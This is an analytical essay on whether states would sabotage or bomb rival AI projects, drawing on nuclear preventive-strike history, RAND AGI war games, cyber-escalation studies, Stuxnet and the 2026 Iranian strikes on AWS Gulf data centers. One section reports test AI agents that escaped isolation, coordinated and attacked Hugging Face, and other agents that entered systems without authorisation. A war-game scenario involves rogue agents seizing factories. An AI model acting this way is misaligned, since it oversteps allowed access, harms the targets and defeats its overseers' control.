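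The statistics and the histories may both be right. The study tests what leads a state to attack or to consider attacking, and a government can consider an attack without yet facing its consequences. Those consequences probably matter more when a leader has to give the order. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that the threat of nuclear retaliation would fail to deter an attack. It provides little evidence about peacetime attacks, because only one of the two peacetime strikes, the 1981 raid on Iraq, falls within its period.

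### American and Soviet plans against China

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to test a nuclear weapon soon. President Kennedy worried that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy key plants. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

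China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea ten years earlier and could threaten American allies in Asia. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China became harder to coerce, but it has never used the weapon. If Kennedy had acted on his fear, he would have risked a war to prevent a danger that the United States has lived with for sixty years.

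The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal and an enormous army. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites, and the Americans made clear that they disapproved. Chinese leaders were alarmed enough to reopen border talks, and in October many left Beijing in case of a surprise attack.

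Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The threat did lead China to negotiate, so if it was a bluff, it partly worked, which might somewhat encourage a supporter of MAIM. But China kept its nuclear weapons and continued the programme that had prompted the threat. It also soon moved closer to the United States, which left the Soviet Union facing two hostile nuclear powers that were on better terms with each other.

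### Israel's raid on Osirak

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. Iraq had fought in three Arab wars against Israel, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused "another Holocaust". Israel had already proposed to Iran in 1977 that they jointly strike Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded it in 1980. Iranian jets then bombed Osirak but did only minor damage.

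Iraq was already at war when Israel attacked, and it could do little to retaliate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had placed it under safeguards, but neither fact satisfied Israel.

The timing of Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor resembles an exposure window. *Military attacks on nuclear facilities*, an encyclopedia article, notes that bombing a working reactor can spread dangerous fission products. Israel therefore had reason to attack before Osirak began operating, and that deadline came well before Iraq could have had a bomb.

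Whether the raid made Israel safer is still disputed. Political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it could apply later if it acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors, not to make plutonium for weapons there. After the raid, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and it was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the effort in 1991.

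The raid partly achieved what Israel wanted. It destroyed the reactor, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again. A defender of the raid could add that Iraq might have sought the bomb anyway, and would then have had a reactor as well. But Iraq hid its nuclear work, and some sites escaped the American bombing in 1991 because the United States did not know about them or could not find them.

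Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that has only begun research may find rebuilding too expensive or fail to find another supplier. One with some of the necessary technology might give up or become more determined. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its officials have more to lose by stopping, so an attack may speed up the program.

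If the same is true of AI, a strike would be least likely to have a lasting effect on the leading developer. The developer would lose chips and buildings, but its researchers would still know how to train the model. Losing enough chips could delay the developer by months or years, since few factories can make replacements. That delay might be enough for a rival that only wanted time to catch up, but it would not remove the fear of permanent domination.

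Syria is a better example of what an attacker hopes for. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor at al Kibar before it began operating, few leaders condemned the raid, and Syria bulldozed what was left. Iraq and Syria each had a single site essential to their programmes, and neither was close to a bomb.

### The wars with Iran

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran and judged an Israeli or American attack less likely than press coverage implied. Neither country had fought an open war with Iran, and bombing seemed unlikely to work. Iran had spread its nuclear programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

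Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later by bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and nuclear facilities at Isfahan. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said Iran might be only months from a nuclear weapon, although American intelligence agencies had said that spring that Iran was not building one. Iran had no nuclear weapons but had a large missile force. It fired missiles at Israel throughout the war and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The war ended in a ceasefire after twelve days.

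Thirteen years passed without an attack, which is consistent with the forecast that one was unlikely. During that time, one obstacle disappeared when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, giving them the violent history that Fuhrmann and Kreps had thought was missing. Those exchanges, and Israel's war with Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, also left Iran less able to defend itself or retaliate. Israel and the United States attacked even though the other obstacles remained, including the dispersal of Iran's sites.

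The attack also did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium had gone, and a second, wider war in 2026 brought further attacks on its nuclear sites. Iranian drones then struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, so the war also harmed an American company and the countries that hosted it. A caption in Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) calls Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr a "potentially catastrophic target".

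Iran is also an exception to a pattern that Braut-Hegghammer observed in 2011. Until then, states had attacked rivals that they suspected of working towards a nuclear option, not rivals on the threshold of a bomb. That pattern fits poorly with the idea that a state is most exposed just before it becomes dominant. A late attack may seem more necessary, but it is less likely to work because the target usually has more sites and expertise by then. In the worked example of the exposure window, the chance of success stayed at 0.60 until dominance. If it fell to 0.30 as the project spread to more sites, bombing would no longer be worthwhile even for a rival that was 90 per cent sure of the danger.

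Israel and the United States nevertheless attacked Iran at a late stage. They had unusually good intelligence and control of the air, and could expect Iran's retaliation to be painful but bearable. If China or the United States attacked the other, it could not expect the retaliation to be bearable.

### Simulated crises over AI

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations for officials, companies and academics. In its published "Day After" exercises, ten to sixteen players act as the president's senior security advisers for two hours, discuss courses of action that a fictional staff has prepared, and recommend a response. The scenario then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to advise the president again.

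The exercises in which many players were willing to sabotage a Chinese AI system came closest to a decision about preventive attack. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, the threat was less immediate. China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then an American company claimed it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

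Players often favored more investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to government data, but they disagreed about China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up American work, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had received the same intelligence, so what they already believed about AI largely determined what they recommended. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow, though those procedures are one of the few things that might catch a mistake.

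*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, about a cyberattack instead of a race. In four sessions that began in spring 2025, players learned that a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the United States, that 26 people had died in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories around the world.

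The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they needed China's immediate help to shut down networks. The players recognised that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely.

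Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed the players towards stronger action to prevent them, even if that action was itself disruptive. They also identified steps that would help no matter who was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, players in every session wanted to attack it, with ideas ranging from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues do not say what the players would have done if the data center had been in China.

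Analysts from RAND and other research organisations took 33 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and current or former members of the US government took the other 17, seven of them at the most senior level. Only one session consisted entirely of officials. The report does not compare the officials' choices with the analysts', so it cannot show whether experience in government made players more cautious.

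Players of the game Intelligence Rising usually form four teams, some of which represent governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This is closer to the situation that MAIM describes, but "sometimes" is too vague to give a rate. The developers also wrote the rules, which determine what a team must give up to launch a military attack and how likely the attack is to work.

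### From nuclear programmes to AI projects

The players in an exercise only give advice. In the nuclear cases, officials often studied attacks and sometimes recommended them, but leaders usually held back. The exercises are therefore best compared with the near-attacks in Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset, and the fact that many players are willing to strike does not mean that leaders would often do so. Players also face no consequences for a mistake, whereas a president who ordered an attack would have to answer for the war that followed. But a real president might also face pressure from voters, allies or the armed forces that a two-hour exercise cannot reproduce.

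The nuclear record has a different weakness, which is that most of the attackers were stronger than their targets or already fighting them. Under MAIM, a country that has fallen behind in AI would threaten the leader, and in the main example China would threaten the world's strongest military power. Few of the historical cases resemble that. After the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to attack Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither was interested. Libya's failure is weak evidence of what China could do, because China could act without allies, but China would still be attacking a country that could destroy it.

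Fuhrmann's survey includes only one actual attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. Ukraine's more recent strikes on Russian data centers also suggest that a nuclear arsenal does not protect such sites once a war has begun. In both cases the attacker was already under attack, so it had much less to lose than a government at peace.

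The factors that predicted attacks on nuclear programmes also apply unevenly to the United States and China. The two countries' interests differ widely, and they fought each other in Korea, though more than seventy years ago. China is an autocracy and the United States is a democracy, so judging by regime type, an American attack on a Chinese AI project is more likely than the reverse. This would fit Stokes's proposals better than the usual account of MAIM, in which China does the sabotage. But the United States and Israel carried out many of the recorded attacks, so the pattern may partly reflect which countries had the enemies and air forces for such attacks.

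RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. Kennedy knew roughly what a Chinese bomb could do but could not predict how China would behave once it had one. A president considering an attack on an AI project would have the same trouble predicting a rival's behavior, and would also know less about what the AI could do.

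The record therefore suggests that a peacetime bombing of an American or Chinese AI project is unlikely, even if officials in both countries draw up plans for one. It is much less reassuring about a war that had started for other reasons, or about covert sabotage. Kennedy's advisers considered using saboteurs as well as bombs, and a government unwilling to attack openly may still hope that a covert attack would have few consequences for it.

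## Whether cyber sabotage stays short of war

Supporters of MAIM expect hackers to do most of the sabotage. For that to work, a cyberattack has to set a rival's AI project back far enough to matter without provoking the rival into war. Most researchers who have looked for escalation after cyberattacks have found little, but they have also found little sign that cyberattacks achieve much. The two findings may be connected, since governments seldom go to war over an attack that does no lasting harm.

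### How the public reacts

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people treat a cyberattack as less serious than a physical attack that does the same damage. Such a difference would be a "firebreak", named after the cleared strip of land that keeps a forest fire from spreading. They described one experiment for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, each read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The attackers used hacking, aircraft or nuclear weapons and did varying amounts of harm. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent of respondents were willing to retaliate with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear.

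*Responding to Uncertainty* reports that a 2019 article by Kreps and Schneider also found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks than after physical attacks with the same effects. This helps the case for MAIM. However, 42 per cent is a lot of people willing to bomb another country over a cyberattack, and the firebreak may not be a clear line. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, who found that support for harsher retaliation rises steadily as an attack seems more severe, with "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks.

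An attack on an AI project could seem serious to a president who thought the project would decide the country's future, even though most people might consider it mild because it would probably kill nobody.

Doubt about who is responsible also makes people less eager to retaliate. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 American respondents, found this effect, but also found that people give the benefit of the doubt less often to rivals than to allies. That matters in a contest between two leading AI powers, because each would suspect the other first.

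*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (Atlantic Council, 2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, compares YouGov surveys of 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals in a territorial dispute. Jensen and Valeriano varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose cyber operations in reply.

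Escalation was the least popular choice in all three groups. About 10 per cent of the Americans, 16 per cent of the Russians and 6 per cent of the Israelis chose it, and the American share was almost the same whether or not the crisis began with a cyber incident. About 53 per cent of the Russians chose to de-escalate when they had cyber options, compared with 49 per cent when they had none. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, but only 66 did when they had them. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations often give states a way out of a crisis. They also call them "weak instruments of coercion", which counts against using them as a deterrent.

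The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment with 800 people that also found evidence of restraint. Respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time, although the results seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

Critics think Jensen and Valeriano claim too much. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, objects that they did not design their research to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's later essay *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* adds that no two nuclear-armed equals have ever used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis. The criticism is fair, and the survey is hard to apply to MAIM for another reason. Respondents could use cyber operations in place of something more violent, whereas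 under MAIM the sabotage could be what starts the crisis.

### War games with nuclear weapons

Officials may behave differently from the public. According to the Atlantic Council brief, Schneider found that government players in American war games between 2011 and 2016 were reluctant to escalate. They used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, because they feared that hacking might raise the risk of nuclear war.

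Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger series of games with 580 players in 115 teams. Just over half the players were senior professionals, and 71 per cent were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

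The teams differed only in what they learned about hacking. Some learned that they could break into the neighbour's nuclear command network and probably stop the neighbour from launching its weapons for a time. Some learned that the neighbour could do this to them. Others learned both or neither.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
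|---|---|---|
| It could hack the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Each could hack the other | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour could hack it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

The average group had fewer than 30 teams, so the figures for nuclear use represent only a handful of teams. Even so, vulnerable players mostly became more cautious, contrary to the common fear that a state will rush to use its weapons if it doubts they will work. Being able to hack the neighbour made teams bolder, and many combined hacking with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by conventional attack. Some vulnerable teams took a different risk by giving junior commanders or automatic systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

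The games also offer a rough test of whether shared vulnerability restrains hackers, as MAIM requires. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams that could hack the neighbour without being vulnerable themselves did so. Teams that were also vulnerable hacked about half as often. But in the second scenario, 92 per cent of the vulnerable teams used their access, compared with 82 per cent of the others. If governments behaved the same way, mutual vulnerability might discourage sabotage in a mild dispute but fail when one of them thought its survival was at stake.

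Players often said hacking was less escalatory than the alternatives and harder to trace. But the games had no live opponent, so they didn't test whether the neighbour would also see hacking as less escalatory, which is the most important question for MAIM.

The players were also very sure that hacking would work, although they had been carefully briefed on how uncertain its effects were. In the second scenario, more than 30 per cent of the teams that had no access to the neighbour's network still planned a cyberattack on it. A government might similarly rely on its hackers to stop a foreign AI project and discover too late that they couldn't.

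In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview, Schneider says she was at first baffled that uncertainty about cyberattacks made players slow down. She now worries more about the confidence that cyber weapons give their owners. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she argues that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit people's trust in data to degrade their decisions. She is writing about nuclear forces, but some sabotage of AI would have a similar effect. A developer that found its training data corrupted would no longer know what its models had learned, and a government that relied on those models would have to consider what else might be wrong.

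The newest evidence is about threats and comes from *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), which describes 394 games of Tantalus played by 1,090 people. Players first chose an action, then heard any threats from the others, and could then change their choice. This made successful deterrence observable, which it normally isn't because the deterred action never happens.

Threats of cyber retaliation changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. This counts only somewhat against MAIM, because Tantalus tested threats of punishment, while MAIM relies mainly on convincing a developer that its project will fail. A bigger problem for MAIM is that threats deterred players from cyberattacks just as well as from conventional attacks, so the leading AI power could perhaps deter the hackers on whom MAIM depends by threatening retaliation. Players seldom tried to deter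 cyberattacks, apparently because they regarded them as inevitable.

### Real cyberattacks

Governments have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, explain this partly by secrecy. A government that suffers a covert attack can ignore it or delay its response, since the public may not know and the attacker can deny it. Attackers also have reason to hold back, because a destructive attack might reveal the access to a rival's network that they use to gather intelligence. A state practising MAIM would therefore risk losing its view of the rival's project when it most needed to know how far the project had come.

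States have also used cyberattacks to avoid more serious conflict. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone and attacked ships, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation rather than air strikes. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* calls this "accommodative signaling", a way of responding without escalating, and says it is most useful alongside other signals.

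The record is less reassuring if more damaging cyberattacks count as escalation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, lists attacks that damaged Iran's centrifuges, disrupted British hospitals and cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter. Healey and Jervis think hacking can relieve pressure in calm times but may add to it in a crisis.

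Valeriano and Jensen, in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, conclude that cyber operations have been neither escalatory nor particularly effective at decisively achieving what governments wanted. This history gives little support to critics of MAIM who warn that hacking leads to war. But MAIM's defenders can't simply rely on it either, because they need attacks that do considerably more than most past ones did.

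The exceptions that worry researchers mostly involve nuclear forces. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a state might wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear deterrent. It might mistake spying for an attack, or malicious software might spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Sabotage of an AI developer could lead to the same mistake if the developer shared a data center or network with the armed forces, which the saboteur might not know.

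*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines how states can confuse spying with preparing to attack. Hackers usually have to enter a network long before they can damage it, and a victim that finds them cannot easily tell why they are there. MAIM would make such intrusions routine, since rivals would need to watch each other's AI projects and be ready to disable them. A developer that discovered foreign hackers just before an important training run would have to guess whether they were spying or preparing sabotage.

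### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which Hendrycks cites as a precedent for covert sabotage, struck Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted it. According to the journalist David Sanger, whose 2012 account drew on unnamed officials, Washington wanted to slow Iran's enrichment and persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb. The software hid the damage from the plant's operators, and its makers hoped Iranian engineers would blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

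Analysts disagree about how much Stuxnet achieved. David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security thought it was probably why Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally estimated that it delayed Iran's program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, thought the evidence of any serious delay was weak, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. She added that the attack had alerted Iran to weaknesses that it could then repair.

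Iran's output could have grown even faster without Stuxnet, so rising output does not rule out a delay. But any estimate of the delay depends on a guess about what Iran would otherwise have done, and the officials who gave the highest estimates had reason to view the operation favorably.

Security researchers in Belarus found Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread well beyond Natanz. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran did not retaliate with military force. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks and for a 2012 attack that disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. These attacks may have been revenge for Stuxnet, although Iran was also under heavy sanctions and had suffered other cyberattacks by then.

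Stuxnet therefore supports the claim that a government can do physical damage by hacking without starting a war. It is only modest evidence that such damage lasts, and almost no evidence that sabotage deters, because Iran kept enriching uranium both before and after it knew about the sabotage. If the operation did help keep Israel from bombing at the time, it only delayed an attack, since Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in 2025.

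Iran was also far weaker than the countries that attacked it, so it may have held back more from fear of American retaliation than from tolerance for sabotage. China or the United States would have many more ways to hit back.

### What would be different about AI

A delay of 18 months would matter more in AI than it did in Iran, because it might be enough for a rival to catch up if the leading country is only months ahead. But AI development may be harder to set back for long. Iran had to install new centrifuges, whereas AI developers save copies of a model as they train it and can often go back to one made before the sabotage. To cause a long delay, a saboteur would probably have to damage scarce equipment, corrupt the work for months without anyone noticing, or attack repeatedly. Each of these would make the attack look more serious if the victim found out.

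The victim's response would depend partly on what it thought was at stake. In the worked example of the exposure window, the rival's expected loss from covert sabotage was only 6, assuming mild retaliation, compared with 20 from bombing. Most of the evidence from surveys and real incidents supports that assumption for ordinary cyberattacks, but it doesn't show how a government would respond to an attack on a project it believed would decide its survival. If the expected loss from sabotage rose to 15, the rival would have to be about 63 per cent sure of the danger before attacking, instead of 25 per cent.

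Training also often goes wrong for innocent reasons. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, almost eight a day, according to its 2024 technical report. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Such frequent failures make sabotage easier to hide, but they also give a nervous developer more occasions to suspect it.

Suppose a project has 1,000 serious failures in a year, five of them caused by sabotage. Its investigators recognise 90 per cent of sabotage and wrongly blame it for only 2 per cent of ordinary failures. They would still report about 24 cases of sabotage, of which about 20 would be false alarms. If a rival's sabotage campaign had instead caused 50 of the failures, most of the reports would be right. But officials in a crisis might assume that there was a campaign and treat each new report as confirmation.

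A false alarm of this kind could lead the developer's government to retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. The rival would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Its denial would do little to convince the government, since a real saboteur would also deny responsibility.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because a rival that mistakes sabotage for a hardware fault won't be deterred by it. The saboteur could claim responsibility, but it would then lose the deniability that makes cyberattacks relatively safe. It also can't easily demonstrate its abilities in advance. Booth and Reddie point out that a cyber weapon often loses its value once the target knows about it, because the target can repair the weakness. The United States tried a middle course in June 2019, when it let it be known that it had placed malicious software in Russia's electricity grid as a deterrent. A government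 could similarly hint that it had access to a rival's data centers, but the rival would then look for the intrusion.

### When the attacker is an AI

Several incidents in 2026 further complicated attribution. In the largest, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13 during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Also in 2026, AI agents under test entered the Australian Medicare portal without authorisation, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

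A government could plausibly mistake an intrusion like these for an attack by another state, though this is an inference. Christopher LaRoche has raised the possibility of American agents breaking into Chinese systems, and the RAND players who faced a fictional wave of cyberattacks could not tell whether China or a runaway AI was responsible. Investigators would have real evidence that the intrusion came from an American company, but they could still wrongly conclude that someone had ordered it.

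It might take days to learn who was responsible for an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, the US government could have spent that week sincerely denying any American involvement, and would then have had to change its story. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September might help correct the record quickly, but only if the company had worked out what happened and told its government.

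Runaway agents would also give saboteurs a new excuse. A state could deliberately attack a rival's AI project and blame a test gone wrong. After a few genuine accidents the story would be plausible, and the rival would have little way to check it without access to the records of the company that supposedly ran the test. A government that expected this excuse might reject it even when it was true.

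## What attacks on data centers achieve

A government that doubts its hackers can hold back a rival's AI project might consider bombing it. A missile destroys equipment, which the developer can't restore from a backup but can replace by buying more. If the damage delays the project by only a few months, the attacker must soon attack again or accept failure. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf provide one example of how long an attack can keep commercial sites out of service, but there are only estimates of how long an attack would set back American or Chinese AI.

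### The strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, in the first days of its war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones to strike two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

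According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon first said that "objects" had hit a data center and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. It said it would need several hours to reconnect the site once they allowed it. A day later, Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires.

Amazon groups its data centers into regions of at least three zones. The zones in a region have separate power and cooling but lie within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others can take over. The Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, several payment firms and three large Emirati banks reported disruptions. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical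 disasters* described the effects as local and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that software faults at Amazon had caused.

The drones may have destroyed few computers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, cites an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider. In the Dubai data center that took a direct hit, 14 racks of servers were out of action and another five were affected. Water had also leaked in and the cooling had failed. If those figures are right, the site stayed closed far more because of damage to the building and its support systems than because of lost servers. Such a strike would only partly serve an attacker who wanted to destroy a rival's chips, because the owner might be able to salvage them and use them elsewhere.

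Repairs went badly, partly because the war continued. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24, and a second Amazon site there was damaged in April. On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore anything stored only in one of the UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). By then, the third UAE zone, which had been working normally in March, was also on Amazon's list of affected zones, and the whole Bahrain region was offline. *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) found no improvement by October 26, and Amazon does not plan its next update on Bahrain until early 2027.

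Most customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. Amazon says most of its customers have resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers without a copy elsewhere fared worse. In September, the database company MongoDB was still telling customers, in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that their systems in Bahrain could neither run nor be moved.

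### What Iran said it was doing

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon ran computing work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities in the United States, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data. It is therefore unclear whether Iran harmed the American war effort. The Iranian news agency Mehr argued in an article that a data center serving both economic and military purposes loses its immunity as a civilian site, an argument that would make many commercial data centers fair targets.

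On July 21, after fighting had resumed, the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) notes that neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed the attack, and that Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for months. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, later claimed in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that satellite images confirmed the attack. But the ABNA article also says that work on the UAE's huge AI campus has stopped completely, which Reuters and the company leading the project both contradict, so the article is not a reliable source for the missile claim.

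If the missiles did hit, they could have had little further effect on Amazon's service. Iran presented the attack as retaliation for a US action, and for that purpose it did not matter much whether the site was working.

The strikes also did little to stop companies from building in the region. EnterpriseAM reports that construction continued on Gulf AI projects worth more than $100 billion, although insurance costs rose sharply and some developers' boards became more cautious. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament was still warning governments and companies not to help AI firms that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran, which suggests that the strikes had not deterred such help.

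### How far the case applies

Iran hit these commercial cloud sites during a war, in countries that host American forces. It was not trying to keep anyone from reaching superintelligence. The strikes therefore can't show whether fear of an attack would make an AI developer stop.

The Amazon case is also an uncertain guide to how long an AI project would be out of action. Amazon had little reason to hurry back into a war zone when most of its customers had moved. A government that thought its survival depended on a project would spend more and accept more danger to its builders. But Amazon's customers could move only because it had room for them elsewhere. The developer of a leading AI model would need an enormous number of specialised chips, all connected, and there might be no spare cluster of that size.

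Financial losses alone would probably not hold back a large company or a superpower. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. By comparison, Amazon plans to make about $220 billion in capital investments in 2026. A rival would therefore have to hope that the attack caused a longer delay than the leader could tolerate.

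### From destroyed chips to lost years

A researcher whom Oscar Delaney mentored has built a quantitative model of how much time that might be. It estimates how far the United States or China could set the other back by destroying computing power, in these steps:

1. Choose the AI system that the attacker wants to prevent, such as a superintelligence, and estimate how much "effective" computing power it would take to build. Effective computing power is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method needs half as many calculations for the same result, every chip counts double.
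2. Forecast how much computing power each country will have. The model combines a forecast of global growth with data on existing clusters from the research group Epoch AI. It gives China about 14 per cent of the world's total, falling to 9 per cent by the time of the attack as the United States restricts its access to chips.
3. Forecast how fast algorithms will improve. This also depends on chips, because researchers, and increasingly AIs, use them to run experiments.
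4. Remove the chips that the attack destroys or prevents from being made, and run the forecast again. The delay is the difference between the two dates on which the country reaches the target.

A much simpler version of the model shows why the choice of target matters so much. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, that its total grows 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms make each unit three times as useful every year. Its leading AI company owns a quarter of the chips and would reach a dangerous threshold in one year if nobody interfered. These figures are invented, but three others come from the model: an attack destroys 90 per cent of its target, the company uses 37 per cent of its chips to serve customers, and a government that nationalizes computing power can give the company 90 per cent of what survives, all of it for research.

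| What the attacker destroys | Units left after one year | Delay | Change if the government nationalizes the surviving chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | None | Not applicable |
| Existing data centers | 160 | 2 months | Threshold comes 6 months early |
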